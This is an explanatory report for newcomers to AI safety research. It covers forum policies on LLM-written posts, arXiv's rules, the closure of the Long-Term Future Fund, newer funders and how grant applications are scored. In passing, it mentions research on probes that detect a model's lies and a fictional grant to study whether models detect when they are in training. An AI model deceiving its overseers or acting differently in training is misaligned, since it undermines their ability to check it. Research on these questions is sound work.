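One commenter replied that, according to an essay on research that could help both alignment and capabilities, it is usually better not to do research that would be bad for other people to know about. The developer objected that interpretability might be both dangerous and essential. The commenter answered that the essay favours publishing in such cases, since unpublished research quickly loses its value. Someone else suggested doing the research but sharing it only with trusted people.

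For most newcomers, the last suggestion is probably the best. They are poorly equipped to judge whether an idea is dangerous, and many first ideas are wrong or already known. An experienced researcher can judge both the risk and the quality in private, and can later vouch for the author. Meanwhile, the author can publish something less sensitive, such as a replication or a critique of an existing method. Secrecy still has a drawback, because strangers can't tell whether the author has a breakthrough to withhold. But it doesn't rule out every opportunity, since the developer was about to start the online part of Wentworth's training stream at MATS.

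### Posts written by language models

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) allowed established users to write with the help of a large language model (LLM) if they spent at least one minute per 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. They had to vouch for everything in the post, leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The site's current note on that policy forbids first-time writers from including any AI-written text.

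In practice, the rule about style amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. In March 2026 they replaced the policy with the one in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which sorts text as follows:

| Must go in a labelled block | May stay in the author's own text |
|---|---|
| Text a model wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards | Text a person wrote and a model lightly edited |
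| Text a person wrote and a model substantially revised | Facts, arguments and examples found with a model's help, if the author puts them in their own words |
| Wording borrowed from a model | Code |

The site runs posts through an automated detector and rejects those that score above a threshold. The new policy extended this to established users and lowered the threshold.

The moderators' reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author shouldn't have to admit that a model wrote the sentence and that they don't really believe it. A model's edits can cause the same problem, because models add qualifications and swap words in ways that change the meaning, and authors often don't notice.

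Nanda objected to the new policy in the comments. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's model Gemini turn it into prose in his style, then edits the result. As he read the rules, he would have to label several of his popular posts as machine-written, including his guide to learning interpretability, and he expected readers to take the label as a sign to skip them. The moderators replied that the posts were fine, since none would have triggered the detector and Nanda stood behind their content. Another user also defended dictating posts and having a model clean up the transcript, but later found the cleaned-up versions basically useless and started rewriting everything by hand.

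One person who had written on LessWrong since it began, and had relied on AI for writing since having a stroke, received an automatic rejection. An earlier article of theirs, also written with AI, had reached 156 karma. A user who searched the public list of rejected posts estimated that moderators had applied the LLM rule by hand only about 12 times in six months, and that software had made the vast majority of rejections under the rule.

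The Effective Altruism Forum, a related discussion site, at first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed it unnecessarily, while others claimed to have edited posts substantially when they had barely edited them. In July 2026 the forum began testing automatic labels based on Pangram, a commercial detector that its moderators had found remarkably accurate.

These rules matter to newcomers because good writing used to be evidence of effort. A clear 3,000-word essay on an unfamiliar problem meant that somebody had probably thought about it for days, but now a model can produce one in a minute. One LessWrong user called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work" that using LLMs greatly weakens or even destroys. Readers have also become suspicious. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a reader complains that a long, complicated post from a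 new user with no upvotes is usually machine-written and a waste of time. A newcomer who has spent six months on a long, complicated post may lose readers before they reach the first paragraph.

Lena can reduce this risk by commenting under her own name for a few months first, keeping the post short, and putting a concrete result near the top. Results and code are weaker evidence of her ability than they used to be, because AI agents can now run the experiments. Her answers to unexpected questions are probably better evidence, especially in conversation, where she can't have a model answer for her.

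### Publishing on arXiv

Researchers outside the forum are more likely to find a paper on arXiv, a free repository of nearly three million scientific manuscripts, most of them posted before or without peer review. An author's first paper in a field usually needs an endorsement from somebody who already publishes there. Until January 2026, an email address from a recognised university or research institute was generally enough to avoid this requirement, but it no longer is. The rules in *Math Endorsement*, for example, grant automatic endorsement only to people who have an institutional address and have also claimed authorship of an earlier paper that a co-author submitted.

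Independent researchers without such an address already needed a personal endorsement, so for them the change mainly means that more people are asking the same endorsers. To qualify, an endorser must have posted a certain number of papers in the field between three months and five years ago. arXiv recommends finding an author of a cited paper who can endorse and sending that person the draft. It considers emailing large numbers of endorsers inappropriate. Endorsers confirm that the paper suits the subject and that its author knows the basic facts of the field, but they don't have to confirm that the paper is correct.

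The rule leaves little room for special circumstances. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for a provisional way to submit and for a disability accommodation. The researcher says arXiv's support staff replied that they could not make exceptions.

arXiv has tightened its rules because of the volume of submissions. It received 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Since October 2026, each author has been limited to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time, and rejected papers count towards the total. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who opposes the limits, objects that the time of volunteer moderators now determines how much science enters the record. arXiv also announced a one-year ban for authors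 whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The Next Web pointed out that this will catch only careless authors, and not those whose papers are fluent but wrong.

The monthly limit will rarely affect someone who works alone and writes two or three papers a year. A rule that arXiv introduced in autumn 2025 matters more. It requires position papers and review articles to pass peer review elsewhere first, as Avasthi notes. Much conceptual writing on alignment is close to a position paper, so LessWrong remains the easier place to publish it.

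Lena could publish her experiment on both LessWrong and arXiv. LessWrong's moderators would judge her first post without needing anyone to vouch for her, while arXiv would require an endorser before considering the paper. She should therefore post on LessWrong first, correct the mistakes readers find, and then ask a qualified researcher who has engaged with the work to endorse the paper.

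## Who funds individuals, and with how much money

Lena doesn't need money to write a public post, but she works part-time to pay her rent. To do research full-time, she needs somebody to cover her living costs. Until August 2026, the obvious place for her to apply was the LTFF.

### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

Before it closed, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. It was one of four funds run by EA Funds, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Effective altruism is a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

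Its grants to individuals varied a lot in size. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds the field, gives the fund's usual range as $5,000 to $200,000. Collman's grant was near the bottom of that range, and Turner's was above it.

Money was still plentiful in 2021. *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) reports that the four funds together moved more than $35 million in 2022, about as much as the LTFF gave away in its whole existence. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and so did the Future Fund, a large charitable fund that FTX's founders had set up earlier that year.

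In 2023 the LTFF wanted about $2.7 million for the following six months but expected only $720,000 in donations. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, offered to match up to $3.5 million in donations to the fund. Donors had used the full match by 21 December.

The fund was also losing people. Its chair had joined Open Philanthropy's staff and planned to step down, partly because the two organisations wanted to be more separate. *EA Funds organisational update* warned that finding a replacement would be hard, as hiring fund managers had been before. A commenter had the impression that one manager handled each grant from beginning to end; if so, every departure made applicants wait longer.

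In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund's departing chair admitted that the wider community had "fairly little insight into the fund's current operations". Three years later, the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimated that the fund was giving about $3 million a year, but this was largely a guess because the fund had not published a report on its grants for a long time. The bulletin also warned applicants to expect delays.

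### Reasons for closing the fund

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back and closing the fund. Caleb Parikh, who led it, gives several reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and adds that other managers may disagree with some of them.

Parikh says that few others made AI safety grants in 2017, but several funders now make many, including grants for people changing careers. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable. Habryka, for example, had just started a new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

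Parikh also doubts that full-time grantmaking suits people who want to form their own views of the field, because it leaves them little time for research or for building organisations. The LTFF had mostly relied on people who did such work and made grants on the side. But a small fund also needs someone with time to review many small applications, and Parikh accepts that full-time staff are better at this.

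The last reason concerns individuals most directly. Parikh writes that many of the grants the managers were most excited about, including grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics, created legal risk for CEA, which housed the fund. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh had started choosing what to consider partly by what CEA could easily handle. Parikh thinks CEA's caution is reasonable but did not want to keep working under it. The new fund at EA Funds can still make these grants, and its staff are trying to make the process easier.

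EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* states that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) no longer takes applications or donations. The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept control of about $2.8 million for people who had already applied and for other projects, with most of it going through Lightcone Commons. The remaining $0.9 million or so went to the new fund. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the charity evaluator Giving What We Can says the managers planned to hand out the last of the money in late 2026.

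### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund is called the Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin, who previously ran an AI grantmaking programme at another foundation, leads it full-time. Parikh is an adviser, but the LTFF's other managers have no role in it. Parikh says they didn't pass on the old name because the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and the new team should earn its own reputation. Giving What We Can likewise will not rely on its evaluation of the LTFF and plans to assess the new fund in early 2027.

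Individuals can apply to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* at any time without an introduction. According to EA Funds, grants are usually between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. They can pay for training as well as research, policy work and forecasting.

The fund's main concern is the shortage of organisations. Its managers expect newly rich employees of AI companies to donate a lot of money, and doubt that the field has enough organisations to spend it well. EA Funds argues that fellowships, courses and research programmes already develop people, while fewer funders help to start the organisations that will employ them. Whether a pilot project happens can depend on a first grant of $25,000. An individual who wants to found an organisation fits this plan very well, and better than one who wants to spend a year on a theory of abstraction.

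The starting money would also pay for only about 20 grants of the LTFF's average size. Spent at the LTFF's estimated recent pace, it would last less than four months. The fund is trying to raise much more, and has promised a first quarterly report by the end of 2026, including how fast it answers applicants.

### How Lightcone Commons divides the money

Lightcone Commons is a platform that lets many funders share applications, advice and costs. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) planned a first round of $15 million to $25 million, with another round every three months. The tentative list of funders added up to about $24 million, including $10 million from Jaan Tallinn (on condition that others matched it), about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz and about $2 million from the LTFF.

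The platform uses the S-Process, which Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has used for years. The S stands for "simulation", because funders can see where their money would go before they commit any (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Evaluators study the applications and recommend grants. In an invented example, Ruth has $240,000 to give away and Sam has $160,000. Neither has time to read hundreds of applications, so they rely on two evaluators, Maya and Omar.

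1. Maya and Omar each list the projects they would fund, in order, as if they were the only funder. They also decide how much each project should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Maya would give Lena up to $40,000, and Omar would give her up to $60,000.
2. Ruth and Sam rank the evaluators in the same way. Ruth wants Maya to have the first $300,000 and Omar to have the rest. Sam wants Maya to have only the first $200,000.
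3. When funders want to pay for the same thing, the software splits the cost in proportion to their budgets, here 3 to 2. For Maya's first $200,000, Ruth pays $120,000 and Sam pays $80,000. Ruth pays the next $100,000 alone. Ruth's last $20,000 and Sam's last $80,000 go to Omar.
4. Maya now has $300,000 to allocate and Omar has $100,000, so they split the cost of any project they both support 3 to 1. Maya pays $30,000 of Lena's first $40,000 and Omar pays $10,000. Omar then adds $20,000 alone, and Lena gets $60,000.
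5. The funders look at the result. If one of them changes a budget or a ranking, the others can respond. The round ends when they have all approved their own grants, and they then have two months to pay.

Maya would stop at $40,000, so Lena gets the full amount only if Omar ranks her high enough to fund her before his money runs out. But no one can veto her grant. If Maya had left her off the list, Omar could still have given her $60,000, though it would have taken more than half of his money instead of less than a third. This helps people with unusual projects, because they need to convince only one evaluator who has enough to spend.

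They also need that evaluator to read the application. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the fund's latest round was under a lot of strain, with more than 200 applications and only about 30 hours of work expected from each evaluator. Lightcone Commons deals with this by letting evaluators ignore whatever they like, and Mowshowitz plans to leave out most projects outside his main interests. An individual's application on an obscure topic could therefore be read only by the platform's staff, who give each application a first rating of one to five stars. A commenter on the announcement asked how much those ratings would influence where the money goes.

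Evaluators' fees may also discourage small grants. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the funding they allocate, so one who allocates $1 million gets $20,000 whether the $1 million funds one organisation or twenty people, even though checking twenty people takes longer. Yet Habryka writes that many of the most effective grants are small.

The new platform, Lightcone Commons, is more open to strangers than the Survival and Flourishing Fund in one respect, because it has dropped the "speculation grant" step. At the Fund, an application normally has to win one of these early grants first, from someone with their own budget. Over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, according to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

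Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says the funders have decided on the grants. Applicants had to wait at least two months for an answer, and then up to a month for the money. One commenter complained that waits of two to five months would be longer than at other large funders. Habryka replied that waits should average about two months once applications stay open, and said he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions in two or three weeks.

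People who cannot wait for the next funding round may get a direct grant from someone a funder has trusted with a budget to spend immediately. If that person pays an applicant $10,000 and the next round awards the applicant $30,000, the first $10,000 of the award refills the budget and the applicant gets the other $20,000. Few direct grants were available in the first round. The eventual goal is for most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

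### Other places to apply

BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation and now makes many small grants through its Rapid Grants programme. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes the first 77, which totalled just over $50,000 and mostly covered computing costs of a few hundred dollars. The programme has now made more than 1,350 grants worth $4.3 million, according to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*. The average is still only about $3,200, but the money can now cover living costs.

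BlueDot Impact's Career Transition Grants are for people who want to work on AI safety full-time, and average about $63,000. Recipients also get introductions to people in the field and regular meetings with an adviser. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* says that work in AI safety is the most useful evidence, but that people who have done none can still apply. Applicants don't have to show that they couldn't change careers without a grant, though they should explain what the money would change.

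Coefficient Giving is stricter on that point. Its *Career development and transition funding* is for people who cannot find enough money elsewhere or whose other funding comes with heavy restrictions. Recipients must report any other income. One of its examples is close to Lena's plan: a physicist with a new doctorate who spends six months studying machine learning and working on interpretability projects. The proposal and personal statement are each limited to 250 words.

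Manifund is a website where people post proposals publicly and individual grantmakers, called regrantors, decide independently what to fund. In 2025 it handled 234 grants worth about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. *Find funding fast* (2026), a Manifund post, recommends newer sources, including a $1 million round for small AI safety grants and a programme by Leo Gao. Gao had already made ten grants of $10,000 and wanted unusual, ambitious ideas that others might hesitate to fund.

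| Source | Purpose | Usual size | Time to a decision | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | Learning, research time, living costs, computing, events | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | People with a worthwhile plan and some evidence that they can make progress |
| BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | Moving into AI safety full-time | $20,000 to $200,000 | Applications always open | People ready to commit full-time |
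| Coefficient Giving | Independent study, degrees, unpaid internships, exploring careers | Depends on the applicant's budget | About 6 weeks | People in any country and at any career stage who lack other funding |
| Manifund | Projects that people propose in public | About $26,000 on average in 2025 | Sometimes a few days | People willing to post their proposal publicly |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | New projects, research and training | $10,000 to $150,000 | Applications always open | Individuals, and organisations starting something new |
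| Lightcone Commons | Anything a participating funder wants to support | No set range | About 2 months; sooner for a direct grant | Individuals, charities and companies in most countries |

According to *Apply for funding*, Lightcone Commons checks whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if so, arranges for a charity to receive the money on their behalf. Some of its funders can also pay for work that doesn't count as charitable. It warns that sending money to Russia or India is nearly impossible. One applicant in India suggested a contract for research services instead of a charitable grant, because Indian law treats the two differently, and Habryka agreed to look into it.

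Some of the LTFF's old managers will also continue to make grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which people from the LTFF's team launched in December 2023. Its purpose is close to the LTFF's, and its *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* lists technical research, policy and training for new researchers. The ARM Fund planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, so applicants to that round could seek its funding without applying separately.

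Some support comes only as computing power. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits on its training service for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The credits would help Lena test her probe on more models, but she couldn't use them for rent.

### Is money easier to get than before?

Someone who is still learning can probably get funding. Lena could apply for a BlueDot Rapid Grant in 15 minutes, hear back within about a week and use the money to take a month off work. If the month went well, she would have better evidence for a Career Transition Grant. BlueDot has awarded nearly $12 million across all its programmes, about three times what the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecast for 2026 and about a third of what the LTFF gave away in nine years. Some of BlueDot's money goes to events, journalists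 and new organisations.

Funding is less certain for people who want to work on their own agenda for years. Career grants are meant to help people move on to something else, usually a job. Wentworth had no such plan, but the LTFF funded him repeatedly. The big funders have far more money than the LTFF ever had, but they mostly make large grants. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant in 2025 was almost $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's was about $390,000. These averages are partly based on estimates and may leave out some small grants to individuals, but a person who needs $60,000 for a year of theory is clearly not their typical applicant.

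For such people, Lightcone Commons is the best replacement for the LTFF. Habryka and Parikh, who used to decide on LTFF grants, are evaluators there and can still recommend individuals. They now have access to much more money, but applicants compete with whole organisations for it. Having the same evaluators also leaves an old problem in place. A commenter on the LTFF's closure pointed out that the field is so small that many grants will go to friends and former colleagues of the grantmakers. A newcomer without such connections should probably also try the Transformative AI Fund, since its new team has no old grantees to favour.

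There are also fewer independent sources than the table suggests. Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, donates to BlueDot. For some weeks in 2026, the two organisations evaluated Coefficient Giving's career applications together. Moskovitz is also one of the biggest funders of Lightcone Commons. An applicant rejected by both BlueDot and Coefficient Giving may have had only one independent evaluation.

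Much of the money also depends on how well AI companies do. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That forecast covers all causes and assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public. Anthropic has since done so. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted passed on Claude's estimate of a 10 percent chance but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI. If so, a crash could shrink most of the sources in the table at once, and a researcher whose grant ended then would have trouble finding another.

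## How an application for a small grant is judged

The LTFF's managers explained their decisions in public for years, so outsiders can see how the fund handled an application, from the form to the payment. The fund has closed, but some of its managers still make grants through the ARM Fund, whose *Our grantmaking process* describes nearly the same steps.

### From the form to the payment

Suppose Lena had applied to the LTFF in 2023 for $40,000 to spend six months improving her lie-detecting probe. Once she had a plan, the form should have taken her less than two hours, according to *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, by a guest manager of one of the LTFF's sister funds. The manager adds that some successful applicants spent ten minutes on it, and suggests sending even a rough plan, with an offer to explain more, and asking for a range of amounts. Lena could ask for $20,000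 for three months and explain what she would do with three more months of funding. The application doesn't need to be polished. Habryka wished applicants would "just pretend they're writing me an email explaining what they plan to do".

A fund refuses some applications without a full evaluation. This is called a desk rejection, and it usually happens because the project has nothing to do with the fund's purpose, as when an animal shelter applies.

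Each remaining application goes to a manager who leads its evaluation, whom the fund calls the principal investigator. The manager weighs the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and may send the applicant questions, interview them or consult people who know the subject. For a $17,000 grant on the security of new biotechnology, the manager asked an academic for a frank opinion, then checked the academic's reasoning with a researcher outside academia. After the evaluation, the manager scores the application from −5 to +5.

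Other managers can then add their own scores, and the application succeeds if the average is above the fund's threshold. Suppose the lead evaluator gives Lena's application 4 and two colleagues give it 2.5 and 1.5, for an average of 2.67. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, the threshold was 2.5 from November 2022 to July 2023 and 2.9 in August 2023, so Lena would have received the grant in June 2023 but not in August.

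In practice, few applications got much discussion. Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, hosted a public question session, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. One manager wrote there that a single person evaluated the vast majority of applications and the chair then checked the result. Another said two or three people usually rated an application, with more for large grants and close decisions.

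Other staff then check approved grants for legal problems, especially under charity law, and almost all pass. The applicant signs the paperwork, and the money usually goes out in a monthly batch, which can add weeks to the wait. When the Long-Term Future Fund tried fixed rounds in early 2025, it set a deadline of 15 February, promised answers by 31 March and expected to send most of the money by 30 April.

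### How many applicants succeeded

From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 each (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It accepted 37.4 percent of all applications and 50.0 percent of those that got past desk rejection, so it must have desk-rejected about a quarter. The median response time was 29 days.

Those odds were unusually good. In 2020 the fund had made 34 grants from 211 applications, or 16 percent, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. The odds then worsened again, with 159 of 825 applications accepted, or 19.3 percent, according to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). Excluding desk rejections, the rate was 23.7 percent, less than half the earlier high.

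The acceptance rate fell mainly because money was short. The fund raised its threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that the higher threshold would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year. The fund raised the threshold again in 2023, then lowered it to roughly its early 2023 level by the following spring, after donations recovered. An increase in irrelevant applications can't explain the fall, because the share of desk rejections went down to about 19 percent. The number of applications also dropped, from about 90 a month in early 2023 to 75 a month in the later period. The fund published much less about its last two years, so its final acceptance rate is unclear.

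### Three kinds of evidence

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth summarises how Habryka thought about applications for alignment research. A successful applicant usually had at least one of these:

- an application that clearly showed they understood the alignment problem and had a real strategy for working on it
- a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted
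- public work, such as LessWrong posts, that showed the same understanding and strategy

Wentworth says few applicants explain their plans clearly, partly because they write to the fund as they would to an academic committee. Newcomers usually rely on their public writing. Over time, people who write a lot also meet researchers who can vouch for them, and they learn from the comments how to explain their plans.

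References matter most when the managers can't judge the work themselves. Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a highly mathematical theory of learning and alignment. Habryka had read relatively little of it and had found nobody who could explain it simply. He based the recommendation on positive references and on Kosoy's contributions to other online discussions, which seemed to show a deep understanding of the problem.

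Applicants who wanted to study needed less evidence, at least while money was plentiful. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) describes a grant of $27,645 for Andrei Alexandru's fees on a master's course in machine learning. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated it, thought Alexandru was clearly interested in AI safety but not yet very knowledgeable or experienced. Hubinger generally favoured paying for such training and saw no strong warning signs.

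Returning applicants were expected to show results. Joe Collman, whose first grant was for $10,000, received $35,000 in 2021 to continue working alone. Adam Gleave interviewed him and credited him with finding a new problem in AI safety via debate, but was uneasy that several years of funding had produced little tangible output. Gleave gave him the benefit of the doubt because the research was inherently risky, but planned to give concrete output more weight if Collman applied again.

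### The two Hamming questions

Wentworth recommends that applicants provide the first kind of evidence by answering Hamming's two questions: which problems in the field are most important, and how are they going to solve them?

A weak answer from Lena would be that interpretability is important and she wants to contribute to it. That explains why somebody should work on interpretability, but not why a funder should pay for her project. A better answer would start with the problem from her post, that asking a model doesn't help if it is lying. It would then say that she wants six months to find out whether her probe also detects lies that nobody told the model to tell, and that she will stop if the probe fails on two models.

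The evaluator could disagree with Lena about which problem matters most and still fund her. Wentworth thinks managers care more about whether the research has some plausible path to being useful. He also warns against inventing a justification for a project after choosing it, because the justification can't improve the choice. Lena should therefore give her actual reason for studying lies, which is that her earlier probe was worse than asking the model.

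Wentworth guessed in 2021, when money was plentiful, that a large majority of people who could answer both questions clearly got funding. By late 2023 the fund was turning down applications it would have accepted a year earlier. Good answers probably still set an applicant apart from the many who couldn't say how their project would help, but the applicant then had to compete with others who also had good answers.

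### Cases close to the line

The managers created fictional applications from details of real ones to show donors what their money would fund. They grouped the applications by how much money the fund would need to afford them, so readers can see whether each would have been funded as the threshold rose.

| Fictional applicant and plan | Amount | Threshold 2.0 (before November 2022) | Threshold 2.5 (to July 2023) | Threshold 2.9 (August 2023) |
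|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly recommended graduate with a doctorate in theoretical computer science; a year studying how advanced models fail | $55,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher with a doctorate in machine learning; a year on a new approach to interpretability | $120,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gifted recent master's graduate; nine months on safety evaluations with a senior researcher | $75,000 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
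| Computer scientist with a doctorate whose earlier upskilling grant led to no substantial results; a year on the theory of agents | $85,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Junior software engineer; six more months of alignment research at a notable institution | $40,000 | No | No | No |

The fourth applicant has a doctorate but produced little with an earlier grant. The fifth would cost little to fund and has a place at a good institution, but still falls below the lowest threshold. The managers warned that the short descriptions leave out much of what they considered, including how well each person suited the project.

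Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants 6 to 12 months' pay for a project that a mentor likes but the managers don't find compelling. The applicant has attended some reading groups or conferences and is above average, but not exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind was just above the threshold of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. A stronger record or more signs of dedication would help the applicant, and signs of deceit would hurt.

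A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund describes nine more fictional cases that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, but doesn't say which were which. The applicants for all four technical AI projects had already published research. One, who works full-time in industry, asks for $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. Another asks for $60,000 to spend six months studying whether models can detect when they are in training.

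Lena had one public post and no publications, so she would probably have been a weaker candidate than these applicants. Her subject would also have counted against her. By 2024 the fund had become stricter about one kind of interpretability research because other funders and employers had started to support it.

### Betting on a few large successes

Hits-based giving means funding many risky projects and expecting a few large successes to justify the rest. The ARM Fund compares it to venture capital. EA Funds expects most grants from the LTFF's successor to achieve little or nothing.

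The LTFF's voting suited this approach. When one manager was very excited and the others were fairly neutral, the fund leaned towards making the grant. If the average score had to reach 2.9, scores of 5, 2 and 2 would pass, while three scores of 2.8 would fail. Zhang and colleagues describe a split over a $99,330 grant to a group that maintains websites for the AI safety field. The lead evaluator strongly supported it. Two other managers studied it closely and doubted that it was good enough, but it passed the vote. The managers reasoned that a project with a chance of great success is more likely to greatly excite one person than to please everybody. The risk is that the most enthusiastic evaluator may be the one who has made the biggest mistake.

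An invented calculation shows what such a fund has to estimate. Suppose a $40,000 grant raises a person's chance of a research career from 30 percent to 50 percent. Five such grants cost $200,000 and, on average, produce one researcher who would not otherwise have become one. The general formula is

cost per additional researcher = size of the grant ÷ (chance with the grant − chance without it).

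The chance without the grant is the counterfactual, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance without the grant | Chance with the grant | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $100,000 |
| 30% | 50% | $200,000 |
| 45% | 50% | $800,000 |
| 50% | 50% | No additional researchers |

If BlueDot would have paid for the same six months, Lena's chance without the LTFF might be 45 percent. A fund that ignored this would divide $40,000 by 50 percent and put the cost at only $80,000. Impressive applicants are also less attractive than they look, because they are the most likely to find money or a job elsewhere.

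The calculation treats all researchers as equally valuable, which a hits-based funder doesn't believe. In the 2023 question session, a manager estimated that employing a marginal alignment researcher, someone only just worth funding, costs about $100,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, paying that forever equals a lump sum of $1 million. The manager thought a decent number of people might be worth ten times as much.

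Suppose the grants produce ten additional researchers, each of whom costs $1 million to employ. Nine do work worth exactly that much, so the field gains nothing from them overall. The tenth does work worth $10 million, a gain of $9 million. If the grants cost $200,000 per additional researcher, or $2 million in total, the net gain is $7 million. At $800,000 each, or $8 million in total, it is only $1 million. Without the tenth researcher, the grants would have lost money either way. The case for small grants therefore depends on whether the person needed the grant and whether they will turn out to be exceptional, both of which are very hard to know in advance.

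The LTFF's managers didn't usually do this calculation for each application. Their scores mostly reflected how likely a grant was to reach the threshold, and were precise only near it. They also had to consider harm, which the calculation leaves out. An investor in a failed company loses only the investment, but a bad grant could speed up dangerous AI development or make an unsafe system look safe.

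### Personal networks and conflicts of interest

A former manager of the fund, commenting on the departing chair's reflections, was sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles and with relatively little supervision. The manager wanted the fund to hire more full-time staff from a wider pool, even if they had less expertise.

The fund's own records fit this concern. In a rough breakdown of about 200 applications, 50 to 60 percent of applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community and fewer than 5 percent through an online search. Knowing someone involved could also affect a decision. In 2021 Fabio Haenel received $1,571 for a two-week summer school on science diplomacy. The head of EA Funds had met Haenel and formed a good impression. Because a thorough investigation would have been out of proportion to so small a grant, the evaluator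 sensibly accepted Haenel's own judgement that the course would be useful. But a stranger making the same request would not have had the benefit of that good impression.

The managers could reply that anyone could apply without an introduction, and that public writing let strangers prove themselves. Zhang also said the fund had made few grants in developing countries because it received few relevant applications from them. That explains who applied, but the fund's acceptance figures don't separate applicants the managers knew from those they didn't, so they don't show how much a connection helped.

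Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when most of the people who understand a subject have worked together. One manager had a small tie to a group that might apply and expected to withdraw from any decision about it. Withdrawing removes the obvious bias but may also remove the person best able to judge the work. Lightcone Commons waived its fees on the last of the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* objected that bias in choosing recipients mattered more than fees. The commenter thought such conflicts were inevitable, and acceptable if people recognised them.

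### Slow answers

The fund's median response time was 29 days, but the mean was 54 because some applicants waited much longer. One critic in the question session called the problem severe. The fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, but the critic understood that some applicants were waiting weeks longer and sending several emails to find out what was happening.

The managers accepted much of this but pointed out that the fund had grown from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, and that most managers worked on it for only 3 to 10 hours a week. The collapse of FTX brought more applications and made each decision harder. In 2023 the fund put about 40 percent of the grants above its threshold on hold until it could raise more money. Someone with experience in nonprofit fundraising guessed that taking two months was still faster than 80 percent of foundations.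 The critic replied that a fund should be able to adapt to higher demand within eight months to two years.

Slow decisions hurt individuals more than most organisations, which have other income while they wait. Someone who has given notice at work needs to know when the money will arrive. Yet after a later pause in its grantmaking, the LTFF put registered charities first for operational reasons and asked individuals to allow extra time, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*. The successor fund has made speed a priority, but at its launch it declined to promise a response time.

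### Rejection without an explanation

The fund rarely gave rejected applicants feedback. In *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, the founder of an effective altruism group in Romania describes trying, at a London conference in 2022, to get more detail about an application to a sister fund. Many other people there had the same complaint. Zhang had argued that detailed feedback was rarely worth a grantmaker's time, especially for rejected applicants. Managers had few hours available and thought they could do more good by answering faster and evaluating applications more carefully.

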